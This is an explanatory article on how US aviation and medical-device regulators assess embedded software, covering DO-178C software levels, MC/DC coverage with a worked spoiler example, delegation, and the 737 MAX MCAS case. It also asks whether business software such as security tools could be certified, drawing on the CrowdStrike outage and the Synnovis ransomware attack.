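# How aviation and medical-device regulators certify software, and whether the same could be done for business software

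## What does it mean to certify software, and which software is covered?

Certification is a formal finding, by a public authority or a body it recognises, that a product meets stated requirements. Software now runs the flight controls of airliners and sets the dose in hospital drug pumps. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether such aircraft may go into use, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does the same for medical devices. Both expect makers to document how they wrote and tested the software and how they control changes to it. Business software, meaning the operating systems, office programs, databases and security tools that companies and households buy for general use, mostly reaches users without such an examination.

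Strictly, neither the FAA nor the FDA certifies software by itself, though people sometimes call a program "FAA certified" or "FDA approved". The FAA evaluates aircraft and the FDA evaluates medical devices, and each examines the software as part of the product. The FDA "clears" most of the devices it reviews and "approves" the riskiest, and either decision counts as certification only in a loose sense.

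### Approval belongs to the aircraft or the device

The FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and it authorises some equipment, such as radios and flight displays, that manufacturers install in them. The FAA (2012) said its certification staff are concerned with software that affects one of those products, and with software that factories use to make or test airborne equipment. An airline's booking system is outside that description, even if the airline depends on it.

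A company that writes an operating system for several makers of flight computers cannot ask the FAA to certify it separately. Under the FAA's *Reusable Software Components* (2004), the company can instead join a project in which somebody else is seeking approval for an aircraft or a piece of equipment. It hands over its plans, requirements, source code and test results, with a list of the work that remains for the applicant. The FAA writes a letter accepting the component only after it has approved the product. Later projects may reuse the component without a fresh review of its data if it is unchanged, it stays within the limits in the letter and no new concern arises, but acceptance on one project does not guarantee acceptance on the next.

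The reason for this is technical as well as legal. How code behaves depends on the processor, the memory, the settings and the other programs around it, so the applicant has to repeat some tests on the target computer. An operating system that meets its deadlines in one flight computer may miss them in another. Makers of business software usually don't know what machine their program will run on or what the customer will use it for, and any attempt to copy the aviation model has to deal with that.

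The FDA regulates software according to its intended purpose. In American law a medical device is, roughly, a product that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions, Final Guidance*, by FDA officials Fulmer, Paulsen and Deoras (2023), covers only software functions that meet this definition, which it calls device software functions. A program with no hardware of its own, such as an app that analyses a heart trace, can therefore be a device, in which case the FDA reviews only the software. One product can also combine device functions with functions that are not devices.

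### Law, guidance and standards

Statutes and regulations contain little about programming. Most of the detail is in documents that bind a manufacturer only if it chooses to rely on them.

| Layer | Aircraft software (US) | Medical-device software (US) | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Title 49 of the US Code | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Yes |
| Regulation | Title 14, Code of Federal Regulations | Title 21, Code of Federal Regulations | Yes |
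| Agency guidance | Advisory Circular 20-115D | 2023 guidance on premarket submissions | No, but it shows what the agency will accept |
| Industry standard | DO-178C | IEC 62304 | Only if the maker relies on it |

DO-178C, which is identical to Europe's ED-12C, lists the objectives that aircraft software should meet. How many of them apply depends on the software level, a grade from A to E for how bad the effect of a failure could be. FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the circular in the table, accepts DO-178C as one way of showing that software complies with the airworthiness regulations. The circular is "not mandatory and does not constitute a regulation", but a manufacturer who chooses this way must follow it in all applicable respects. A manufacturer who proposes another way must persuade the agency to accept it, and FAA's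 *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), an order to the agency's own staff, warns that such a project may need additional policy and guidance. Manufacturers therefore have good reason to choose the standard, although it is voluntary in law. The same order describes the previous edition, DO-178B, as the typical means that applicants use.

The FDA similarly tells manufacturers that "should" in its guidance marks a recommendation and that they may take another approach if it satisfies the law. The voluntary standards it recognises include IEC 62304, an international standard for the life cycle of medical-device software.

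This layering lets an industry committee revise a standard without an act of Congress and lets regulators accept new techniques case by case. It also means that a proposal to "regulate software like aviation" is incomplete until somebody names the hazard the law is meant to prevent, because the standard only supplies a way to meet an existing duty.

### Who checks, and what they look at

The aviation and medical-device regimes combine outside assessment of the evidence with declarations by makers that their own products comply. The FAA's order describes sampling as the main method of review, and its staff do not read all the code. A reviewer picks a representative set of records and might follow one system requirement through the design and the code to the test results. The FAA can also delegate reviews to designees, whom it authorises to act on its behalf and who often work for the manufacturer.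 Before any review starts, staff decide how much to be involved, if at all, based on the software level, the novelty of the design and the applicant's record.

An FDA reviewer reads the manufacturer's submission, but the manufacturer may self-declare parts of it. For example, it may send a declaration that it conforms to IEC 62304 instead of describing its development and maintenance processes. In the European Union, private organisations called notified bodies assess most devices above the lowest risk class, while makers of the simplest devices declare conformity themselves.

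Evidence for certification can concern the process or the product. Process evidence includes plans, coding standards, review records and quality audits, while product evidence covers how the finished program behaves when tested or analysed and whether the right version is installed. The FAA wants both. Under its order, an inspector checks that the correct build came out of the software library, that the approved loading instructions were followed and that the version numbers in the installed unit match. These checks establish which software is on board, but its quality has to be judged from the earlier reviews and tests. No measurement gives the probability of a rare design error in the way that a load test gives the strength of a wing. Process evidence partly fills that gap, though how well is disputed.

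Leverett, Clayton and Anderson (2017), in *Standardisation and Certification of the 'Internet of Things'*, a study for the European Commission, complained that the FDA lets devices onto the market after reading documents, without testing how they function or how easily staff can use them. The FDA does leave testing to manufacturers, but it requires them to submit system-level tests with expected and observed results. A review of these documents will catch a badly run test only if the flaw appears in them.

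### Safety and security

Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of injury or death, whatever the cause. Security is protection against people who deliberately try to misuse, break into or disable a system. Leverett and colleagues argue that the two fields are merging as machines go online, but they still call for different reasoning. Safety engineers can often work from the probability of a fault, whereas an attacker looks for an unlikely fault and triggers it on purpose, and may do so in thousands of machines at once.

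The harms differ too. Leverett and colleagues give the example of a smart electricity meter, which should not start a fire, leak personal data, make theft easy, or let a foreign power threaten to switch off the supply. Only the fire is clearly a matter for a traditional safety regulator. A regulator for business software would spend much of its time on the other harms.

### Three programs in one hospital

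An infusion pump, whose software controls how fast a drug enters a patient's vein, is a medical device. It falls into one of three risk classes that determine how the FDA reviews it. The FDA asks for its fuller set of software documents, called Enhanced, when a software failure would carry a probable risk of death or serious injury before any protective measures are taken into account. Fulmer and colleagues put a hospital ventilator in that group and a forehead thermometer in the lighter Basic group. A pump delivering a powerful drug presumably belongs with the ventilator. The FDA also considers security. In 2015 it called on hospitals to stop using one pump, the Hospira Symbiq, a year after a researcher showed that an attacker could reach it over WiFi and change the dose.

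Software that schedules patients' appointments is not a medical device under US law. Section 3060 of the 21st Century Cures Act, which became law in December 2016, removed from the legal definition of a device any software function intended for "administrative support of a health care facility". Congress's examples included billing, appointment schedules, admissions, inventory and laboratory workflow. FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019) notes that the agency had not historically treated most of these functions as devices, so the Act largely wrote existing practice into law. For developers who are unsure, *Step 2* of FDA's online questionnaire gives the answer "likely not a device" for administrative and laboratory-records software.

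The exclusion has limits. Laboratory software that stores and displays results is outside the definition, but a function that analyses a device's data and flags a value as out of range is still a device. So are functions that meet the criteria for the highest risk class, and the Act does not change the FDA's authority over software for blood products. The FDA can also regulate an excluded function as a device if it finds that the function "would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences" and follows a set procedure. The Act also excludes electronic patient records on certain conditions. *Are Electronic Health Records Medical Devices*, a chapter from Cambridge University Press, considers whether the government should use this power for those records and finds no answer in the statute.

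The third program is security software on the computers that staff use for everything else. It monitors for signs of intrusion and blocks activity it classifies as an attack. Because it has no medical purpose, the FDA does not review it, and no other American authority has to approve it before sale. Some government buyers ask for certificates, and the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 puts security duties on makers of ordinary software, but neither is equivalent to the approval the pump needs.

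Lawmakers have decided which software to regulate mostly by what it is for. How much a hospital depends on a program hardly matters, except through the FDA's seldom-discussed power to bring an excluded function back under regulation.

### Injury from software outside the line

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to its Falcon software that crashed Windows computers around the world, with no attack involved. That day the American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike technology outage causing global disruption across industries* (2024) described little effect at some hospitals and trouble with medical technology and communications at others. Some hospitals delayed or cancelled procedures or diverted patients, and failures at local emergency call centres added to the disruption.

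A year later, researchers led from the University of California San Diego published an estimate of the disruption in *JAMA Network Open*. They had regularly probed hospitals' public-facing internet addresses and the interfaces through which outside programs request patient data, and recorded which stopped responding. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* (2025), they detected disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%. Of the 1,098 affected services, they classed 239 as patient-facing (such as imaging platforms and the portals where staff look up patient data), 169 as related to hospital operations and 58 as related to research. They could not classify the rest or judged them irrelevant to running the hospital. Many services came back within six hours, but 43 were down for more than 48 hours.

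CrowdStrike called the analysis "junk science" because the researchers had not checked with the hospitals whether the systems ran Windows or had CrowdStrike installed, or whether a failed response was really downtime. These are real weaknesses for any single hospital on the list, but they do less damage to the overall picture. The team monitored the same signals before, during and after the outage, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CrowdStrike crash disrupted digital services at 750+ US hospitals*, and many health systems confirmed interruptions at the time. The figure of 759 hospitals is best read as a rough estimate. It could be too high for the reasons CrowdStrike gave, or too low because the method has difficulty detecting cloud-hosted or firewalled services. The sample also covered only hospitals that use Epic's records software. The researchers measured whether computers responded,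 so their results don't show whether any patient was harmed.

The evidence of injury is stronger in a British case. Synnovis is a pathology partnership between SYNLAB and two London hospital trusts, King's College Hospital and Guy's and St Thomas' (NHS England, *Synnovis Ransomware Cyber-Attack*). On 3 June 2024 criminals hit it with ransomware, which encrypts files so that the owner cannot use them. Hospitals and family doctors in south-east London lost much of their access to blood tests. NHS England's *Update on cyber incident* (2024) of 26 September reported that the two trusts had postponed 10,152 acute outpatient appointments and 1,710 elective procedures. The total for appointments had already reached 9,423 in NHS England's 1 August update, when the rebuilding of more than 60 core laboratory IT systems was still under way. Two years after the attack, Scroxton (2026), in *Scale of Synnovis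 breach widens as Essex NHS Trust comes forward*, reported that one more trust had confirmed the theft of its patients' data.

In 2017 Leverett and colleagues wrote that cyberattacks had so far killed nobody in a hospital. In June 2025 the King's College trust said that a patient had died unexpectedly during the Synnovis attack, and that its safety investigation had found several contributing factors, including a long wait, caused by the attack, for a blood test result. Claims Journal's *Cyberattack on UK Health Firm Contributed to Patient Death* (2025) called it the first known case in which health officials publicly confirmed a link between a cyberattack and a death. The *Health Service Journal* counted nearly 600 incidents connected to the attack, according to BBC News' *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* (2025). Patient care suffered in 170 of them, with one case of severe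 harm and 14 of moderate harm.

The trust named the delayed blood test as a contributing factor in the patient's death, not the sole cause. Pharmacy Business' *UK health officials say patient's death partially down to cyberattack* (2025) noted that the trust did not identify the other factors, and the trust gave neither the date of the death nor the patient's age, so outsiders cannot judge whether a prompt result would have saved the patient. More importantly for regulation, the finding does not establish that a flaw in some product let the attackers in. If they used a stolen password or a badly configured server, approving the software before sale might have made no difference.

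Software accidents have done similar damage without any attacker. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) collects several examples. In 2021 a fault in routing software at the telephone company Orange put French emergency numbers out of action for seven hours, which the chapter links indirectly to five deaths. An English screening system failed to invite some older women to a final breast-cancer check, and an estimate reported in 2018 was that between 135 and 270 of them may have had their lives shortened. The final report traced that error to a mismatch between how the national service specification expressed age and how the IT system defined it. The chapter argues for more rigorous verification, so its examples are not a random sample, and several of the death counts are estimates. Still, they show that software can contribute to injury without controlling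 a medical device or an aircraft.

The remaining questions are how well the aviation and medical-device regimes work on the software they cover, and whether a regulator could apply anything similar to the software they leave out.

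## What must the makers of aircraft software show?

The makers of aircraft software must show that each program does what the aircraft's designers require of it. The designers must separately show that their requirements keep the aircraft safe, and the software's makers largely take that work on trust.

### From failure conditions to software levels

An applicant for approval of a large airliner must carry out a system safety assessment, a structured search for risks in the design of the aircraft's systems, and show that the systems meet the safety requirements. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a regulation in force since 26 September 2024, revised criteria that dated from 1970. One addition requires applicants to limit the chance that two failures together cause a catastrophe when either could go undetected for more than one flight. A companion circular, the FAA's *System Design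 and Analysis* (2024), describes acceptable ways to comply.

Much of the method comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. SAE's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) recommends, among other practices, validating requirements (checking that they are the right ones) and verifying the design against them. A companion document, ARP4761A, covers safety assessment techniques. According to Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained*, the FAA still formally recognises the older edition, ARP4754A.

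Engineers work out how each of the aircraft's functions could fail and how that would affect the aircraft, the crew and the passengers. "The brakes do not work on landing" is a failure condition, whichever component caused it. Each failure condition falls into one of five classes, from "catastrophic" to "no effect", and the worse the class, the rarer the condition has to be.

For a catastrophic failure condition, the limit is about one occurrence in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, this comes from the aim of having less than one accident in ten million hours from all of an aircraft's systems together. If a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate. The 100 is an assumption, so the limit is a convention for dividing up risk, not a measurement.

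Each program then gets a software level based on the class of the worst failure condition it could cause or contribute to. That level determines the number of objectives in the table.

| Software level | Worst failure condition | Limit for the failure condition, per flight hour | DO-178C objectives | Objectives needing independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | 71 | 30 |
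| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew close to losing control | 10⁻⁷ | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: much more work for the crew, distress for passengers | 10⁻⁵ | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | May exceed 10⁻⁵ | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | None | 0 | 0 |

The table's counts of objectives come from *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025), which adds that developers of Level E software must still justify that classification to the authority. For an objective "with independence", somebody other than the person who produced the item must check it. Published counts of objectives with independence differ. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, gives 33, 21, 8 and 5 for Levels A to D, three more at every level than the table. Rapita may have included DO-178C's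 three objectives for liaison with the certification authority, which are the same at every level. The lower figures fit the breakdown in *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA. It lists thirteen objectives that start to need independence at Level B, and the five from Level C bring the total to 18.

The number of objectives rises most between Levels D and C. At Level D the developers show that the finished program meets its top-level requirements, and the authority requires little evidence about how the program works inside. From Level C they must also document and check the detailed design and the source code. Level A has nine more objectives than Level C, but six times as many need an independent check.

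The probability limits in the table apply to failure conditions of aircraft systems. DO-178C assigns no failure rate to software at any level. Trade charts can make this unclear. For example, Rapita's lists the limits beside the software levels under the heading "Failure rate", so a reader could conclude that Level A software fails at most once in a billion hours. No test programme before approval could support that figure, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years.

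Hardware and software also fail in different ways. Engineers can run many copies of a valve until some wear out, and they can fit a second valve in case the first fails. A programming error is in every copy of the program from the start, so two identical computers given the same inputs will make the same mistake at the same moment. Sassofia (2023), an aviation training company, describes the controls on software development as qualitative. The software level sets how much care developers must take, but engineers cannot convert it into a number for calculating the probability of a failure condition.

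### Plans, records and tools

According to the FAA's circular, a manufacturer that uses DO-178C has to satisfy every objective for its software level and produce the records that show it. It does not have to follow the activities described in the standard, and can use others if the authority agrees. Holloway, in *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, expects this freedom to surprise people who know the standard only through academic criticism of it. Umer describes an organisation that wrote Level A software in short cycles, using a method called Scrum. Aerospace companies have mostly worked in long phases, finishing each before starting the next. He reports that the project met all the Level A objectives, which shows that short cycles can satisfy the standard. His comparison covers only two projects, too few to show that short cycles generally work better.

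Before writing code, the developers write five plans. The Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, which is mainly for the authority, gives the software level and explains how the team will meet the objectives. The others cover development, verification, configuration management and quality assurance.

Most of the objectives concern verification, which has three forms. People review documents and code against checklists, analysts examine properties such as timing or memory use, and testers run the program. Configuration management links all the resulting records to the right version of the program. Without it, Holloway and Graydon explain, nobody could say which version a test result belonged to, known faults might be forgotten, and a later engineer with a different compiler (the tool that turns source code into a runnable program) might build a slightly different program from the same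 source. The configuration management objectives are the same from Level D to Level A, although the controls on some records are looser at the lower levels. Quality assurance staff, who must be independent of the developers, check that the team followed its own plans.

Software tools now do much of this work, and a faulty tool could insert an error or hide one. Developers who rely on a tool's output without checking it must qualify the tool, which means producing evidence about it under a separate document, DO-330. EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), the European aviation regulator's counterpart of the FAA circular, refers to five levels of tool qualification, which depend on how developers use the tool and what effect it could have. A tool that writes Level A code must meet the most demanding level. A tool that only measures how much code the tests exercised must meet the least demanding, because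 at worst it could miss a problem.

### One requirement, from aircraft to test

An invented, much simplified example shows how the records fit together. Ground spoilers are panels on top of an airliner's wings that rise after touchdown and reduce lift, so that the aircraft's weight settles on its wheels and the brakes can slow it. If they all rose in flight, the aircraft could crash. The safety assessment therefore classes that failure condition as catastrophic, and the software that commands the spoilers is Level A.

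- System requirement SYS-40: extend the ground spoilers only when the aircraft is on the ground. Treat it as on the ground when both main landing-gear legs bear weight, or when the wheels turn faster than 60 knots.
- High-level requirement HLR-7: the software shall command "extend" if the left leg and the right leg both bear weight, or if wheel speed is above 60 knots. Otherwise it shall command "retract".
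- Low-level requirement LLR-7.1: accept that a leg bears weight only after three readings in a row agree.
- Low-level requirement LLR-7.2: set the command to "retract", then change it to "extend" if the condition in HLR-7 holds.
- Source code: `cmd = RETRACT; if ((left && right) || fast) { cmd = EXTEND; }`
- Test case TC-31: both legs bear weight and wheel speed is 40 knots. Expected result: "extend".

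High-level requirements describe what the software does as seen from outside, and low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write code directly from them. Traceability means documented links between the items in the list, in both directions. A reviewer can follow the links down to find requirements that nobody implemented or tested, and up to find code that no requirement calls for, such as a leftover routine that raises the spoilers whenever a mechanic's test switch is on.

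LLR-7.1 does not trace to any system requirement. The programmers added it because the weight sensors flicker when the aircraft bounces. DO-178C calls this a derived requirement, and the developers have to report it to the people responsible for the safety assessment. They may know something the programmers don't, for instance that the brief delay it adds is too long on a short runway.

Reviewers then check each set of requirements. The high-level requirements must comply with the system requirements, be accurate and consistent, and, at Levels A to C, be verifiable. "The spoilers shall extend quickly" would not be verifiable, because no test could show whether the program met it. At Levels A and B, someone other than the author must judge compliance and accuracy.

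Testers write test cases from the requirements and run at least some of them on the same kind of computer that the aircraft will use. The tests have to include abnormal inputs. If a broken sensor reports a wheel speed of 900 knots, HLR-7 as written would raise the spoilers, possibly in the air. A tester who tried that value would find that a requirement about impossible speeds is missing.

Engineers on a real project found gaps like this before they had written any code. Zrelli, Misson and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance*, took a drone's collision-avoidance software through the Level B objectives for requirements, design and code. They described the requirements in Alloy, a formal language whose tool searches for situations that break a stated rule. The tool found one in which the system recognised a collision threat and took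 no avoiding action. One requirement, HLR-008, did not specify when to start a manoeuvre, and another, HLR-009, did not specify which of several threats took priority. The team rewrote both and added two derived requirements. This was a research exercise that never reached full integration or an authority's approval, so it shows how engineers can find such gaps but not how often certified projects contain them.

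### What MC/DC measures

Once the tests derived from the requirements have passed, the developers must identify any code that those tests did not exercise. Holloway stresses that this step, structural coverage analysis, is not itself a form of testing. Unexercised code can mean that a test is missing, that a requirement is missing, or that the code does something nobody intended.

The analysis required depends on the software level. Level D requires none. Level C requires statement coverage, in which the tests execute every statement at least once. Level B requires decision coverage, in which the tests also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which the tests also show that each condition in a decision can by itself change the outcome.

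The spoiler decision has the form (A and B) or C, where A means the left leg bears weight, B means the right leg bears weight, and C means the wheels are turning fast. Three conditions give eight combinations. TTF means A is true, B is true and C is false.

One test, TTF, gives statement coverage, because the code sets the command to "retract", finds the decision true and goes on to set it to "extend". Adding any test with a false outcome, such as FFF, gives decision coverage. For MC/DC the tester needs a pair of tests for each condition, in which only that condition changes and the outcome changes with it:

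- A: TTF gives true and FTF gives false.
- B: TTF gives true and TFF gives false.
- C: TFT gives true and TFF gives false.

Four tests, TTF, FTF, TFF and TFT, are therefore enough. *An Efficient Algorithm for Generating Minimal Unique-Cause MC/DC Test Cases* (Lee, 2025) gives a procedure that produces such a set of N+1 tests for a decision with N conditions, as long as no condition appears twice. Testing every combination takes 2ᴺ tests, so a decision with ten conditions would need 1,024 tests, compared with 11 for MC/DC. A looser version of MC/DC exists for decisions that repeat a condition, because a tester cannot change one appearance of the condition while holding the other fixed. Lee cites an analysis of avionics software in which only 70 of 20,256 decisions repeated a condition.

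The next table compares the correct decision with three versions that a programmer might write by mistake.

| Test (A, B, C) | Correct: (A and B) or C | Mistake 1: A or B or C | Mistake 2: C left out | Mistake 3: (A and B) or C, but not both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | T | T | T | T |
| FTF | F | T (wrong) | F | F |
| TFF | F | T (wrong) | F | F |
| TFT | T | T | F (wrong) | T |
| TTT, not in the set | T | T | T | F (wrong) |

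A tester who used only TTF and FFF, which give decision coverage, would miss all three mistakes. The four MC/DC tests catch the first two but miss the third, even though they give full MC/DC of the faulty code. The third mistake would keep the spoilers down on an ordinary landing, with both legs bearing weight and the wheels spinning. A tester working from HLR-7 would almost certainly try an ordinary landing, which is why DO-178C starts with tests of the requirements and uses coverage only to judge how thorough those tests were. Tests with full coverage can also miss a wrong number. If the programmer typed 80 knots instead of 60, tests at 20 and 120 knots would cover the decision completely without revealing the error.

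Tests that follow the requirements cannot detect some faults in the requirements themselves. Suppose the aircraft lands in a crosswind on a flooded runway, with one leg lightly loaded and the wheels sliding on the water without turning. For this combination, TFF, the program commands "retract", as the test expects, so the test passes. The aircraft is on the ground without its spoilers because the code correctly implements SYS-40, which is wrong. A missing requirement is even harder to notice, because there is no code to cover and no test to fail.

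According to Holloway, the committee behind the 1992 edition, DO-178B, wanted developers of Level A software to explore every logical expression fully, but accepted that this was impractical. As a compromise, it adopted MC/DC, adapted from a technique for testing hardware logic that three aircraft programmes had tried. The supporting document for DO-178C gives less explanation for the lower levels, stating only that the committee considered statement coverage satisfactory for Level C and decision coverage sufficient for Level B. Developers can make MC/DC easier to achieve by rearranging the code, which Lee notes some call "cheating".

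Developers can also check all the combinations by mathematical proof. Using formal methods, they describe a program or its requirements in a precise notation and then prove statements about every case the description allows. DO-333, a supplement published with DO-178C, explains how developers can use such proofs to help meet some objectives that others meet by review or testing. They still have to test the program on its target computer, and the FAA does not let them use DO-333 without DO-178C. Researchers at the University of York and the company QinetiQ had earlier looked for arguments that proof could be at least as convincing as testing, and the subgroup that wrote DO-333 considered their results.

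A proof is limited by the description it relies on and the cases it covers. In the drone project, Alloy checked cases with at most five of each kind of object, and when it found no violation it reported only that the rule "may be valid". Proving that the spoiler code satisfies HLR-7 for all eight combinations would catch all three mistakes in the table, but it would not make the flooded runway any less dangerous, because the proof would not check whether HLR-7 itself is right.

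### The argument that DO-178C leaves unstated

DO-178C lists what developers must show but seldom explains why that is enough. The committee that revised it from 2005 to 2011 was content with the balance in the 1992 edition and, according to *DO178C ED12C Changes and Improvements* (2012), wanted to improve it "without raising the bar". In 2012 the FAA and NASA agreed to write out the reasoning. The result, Holloway and Graydon's Explicate '78, presents the standard as an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim to its evidence. Holloway and Graydon kept to the standard's own words wherever possible and refused to guess at unstated reasons. A former FAA chief scientist for software criticised early versions, and nobody at the public presentations expressed strong doubts that the case matched DO-178C. Holloway and Graydon accept that somebody else could have built a different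 case from the same text.

Makers of aircraft software must show that it performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. They support this claim by showing that the high-level requirements properly carry over the system requirements assigned to software, and that the finished program satisfies the high-level requirements. If both are true, the program is correct.

A separate confidence argument gives reasons to believe the evidence. It covers planning, configuration management, quality assurance, liaison with the authority, the checking of test results and, from Level C up, the low-level requirements and the source code. Holloway and Graydon found that every difference between Level B and Level A belongs to the confidence argument. Seen this way, Level A software meets the same claims about the product as Level B software, and MC/DC and the extra independent checks give more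 reason to believe those claims.

The weak point in the argument is the step from "correct" to "safe", because a correct program can still be unsafe, as the flooded runway shows. Holloway and Graydon conclude that the step is sound in aviation because a separate safety assessment is meant to ensure that the requirements include everything safety needs, so a program that meets them all is safe enough. DO-178C also depends on this assessment to review derived requirements and assign the right software level. If the assessment gives Level D to a program that could bring down an aircraft, the developers can follow the standard and still miss critical errors. They add that this dependence is so hard to find in the text that some of the standard's critics seem unaware of it.

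Holloway and Graydon also observe that if the system requirements fail to account for a hazardous state, or even direct the aircraft into one, developers who follow DO-178C may correctly implement bad requirements. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, likewise puts faulty requirements outside the standard's scope, and notes that investigators had traced some airliner incidents to them. The MCAS flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX later became the best-known case. Holloway and Graydon say the aviation software community understands this dependence on good requirements well, but they warn that DO-178C alone would serve badly any community whose software developers write their own requirements. Much business software is written by such developers, and nobody outside the team gives them a checked list of what the program must never do.

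DO-178C lists completeness among the qualities of good records, but none of its objectives requires developers to show that their high-level or low-level requirements are complete. Holloway and Graydon suspect that some assessors ask for such proof and others don't, which could explain why applicants report such different amounts of effort to gain approval.

They often could find no stated reason why a group of objectives should be sufficient. Members of the committee had tried to write a full rationale and agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but they disagreed, sometimes intensely, about the reasons, and even more about which objectives belonged at which level. In his own reconstruction, Rushby examined the seven objectives for reviewing high-level requirements and took two of them as the main argument, that nothing is missing and nothing is superfluous. He could read the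 others, such as verifiability, partly as support for confidence in those two, whereas Holloway and Graydon put verifiability in the main argument. When careful readers disagree about what an objective is for, a regulator in another industry has little basis for deciding which ones to copy.

DO-178C lets a manufacturer use alternative methods if it can explain why they meet the objectives, but Rushby points out that this is difficult when the standard gives no reasons for its own methods.

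Holloway and Graydon judged the main argument generally adequate in the abstract, but found the supporting arguments hard to assess without details of an actual project. They suggested that the FAA may therefore be wise to approve software only as part of a specific product. This difficulty also limits what anyone can infer from the standard alone about how much its objectives reduce faults. They thought it feasible to replace the list of objectives with an explicit argument for each product, and their work contributed to an FAA effort to define a short set of "overarching properties" that could become an optional alternative to DO-178C.

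## Who checks aircraft software, and what went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX?

The company seeking approval for an aircraft does most of the checking of the aircraft's software. The aviation authority examines samples of the evidence, and it lets engineers the company employs do much of this examination on its behalf. On the Boeing 737 MAX, this arrangement let through a flight-control function that could push the nose down repeatedly because of one faulty sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

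### From the plan to the closing summary

The applicant for a type certificate, which is the approval of an aircraft's design, has to show that the design meets the regulations. If it uses DO-178C, it first sends the authority its Plan for Software Aspects of Certification. At the end it sends an index that identifies the exact version of the program and a Software Accomplishment Summary, which compares the work with the plan and lists the remaining faults. The FAA expects the applicant to produce any other record on request.

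The authority may also review the work while it is going on. In 2003 the FAA described four reviews to its staff:

| Review | Usual timing | What the reviewer wants to know |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Most plans and standards are complete | Would these plans, if followed, meet every objective? Is the software level right? |
| Development | At least half of the requirements, design and code is complete | Is the team following its plans, and does the code trace back to the requirements? |
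| Verification | At least half of the test and review records are complete | Do the tests cover the requirements and the code? |
| Final | The final version is built and verified | Does the product meet all the objectives, and what has happened to the reported problems? |

Staff could combine these reviews or add to them. In 2017 the FAA deleted the detailed descriptions "to allow flexibility in conducting software reviews". If the FAA has no involvement in a project's software, the applicant may treat the objectives for liaison with the authority as met once it has produced the required records, but it must still meet all the other objectives.

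The FAA's 2018 order includes optional worksheets for deciding how closely to oversee a software project. Staff score the project on 25 criteria, and a higher score means less FAA involvement. The maximum total is 212 points, including 10 for novelty and 20 for complexity. The applicant's experience and record and the quality of its designees account for most of the rest. A company with an excellent record could propose a very complex and entirely new design and still score 182, and any score above 130 lowers the suggested involvement for Level A software from high to medium.

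EASA makes the same kind of decision for separate groups of evidence. Under EASA's *21.B.70 Certification specifications* and the rules that follow it, the applicant divides its evidence into these groups and proposes how closely the agency should examine each one. EASA then considers how likely each group is to contain an undetected failure to comply and how much harm that failure could do. It must reconsider if new information appreciably changes the risk, and it may examine any of the data regardless of its earlier decision.

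### Why authorities delegate

Besides individual designees, the FAA can authorise a whole unit inside a large manufacturer, under an Organization Designation Authorization. The unit's members decide on the FAA's behalf whether designs comply, while the manufacturer still pays them.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) is the best account of how delegation worked on the MAX. The FAA set up this panel after the crashes, with members from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. None of the FAA members had worked on certifying the aircraft. The panel counted about 1,500 people in Boeing's unit. The FAA office that supervised them had 45 people, including 24 engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's five aircraft programmes. Besides supervising the unit, the engineers had to decide the questions the FAA had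 not delegated, and some had little experience of key parts of the MAX. Most of the world's aviation authorities use delegation, which gives them access to expertise they do not employ.

It also creates a conflict of interest. A unit member who refuses to sign may hold up a project that matters a great deal to their employer. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's unit members, and the FAA had already made a formal finding on the subject after interviewing them. Boeing's procedures required members to try to settle difficulties inside the unit first, and those who did talk to the FAA had to give the unit a summary of the conversation. Dowling (2021), in *FAA again under fire over MAX certification process*, quoted a government finding that some engineers had approved designs they had worked on themselves.

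### What MCAS did

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) is a function in the MAX's flight-control computer. It pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It acts when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, becomes high.

Boeing first intended MCAS for tight turns at high speed, in which the MAX might otherwise have failed the FAA's handling rules. MCAS moved the stabiliser to change the force that pilots felt on the control column. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably at low speed as it approached a stall, the point at which the wing loses lift. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds by adding values to the table from which the software takes its commands. Because the stabiliser has less effect at low speed, it had to move further, by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of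 0.6.

The MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time and did not compare the two. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down. Pilots could counter it with the electric trim switches, but MCAS reset and pushed again some seconds after they let go. The FAA (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated commands first among the safety issues in its review of the redesigned aircraft.

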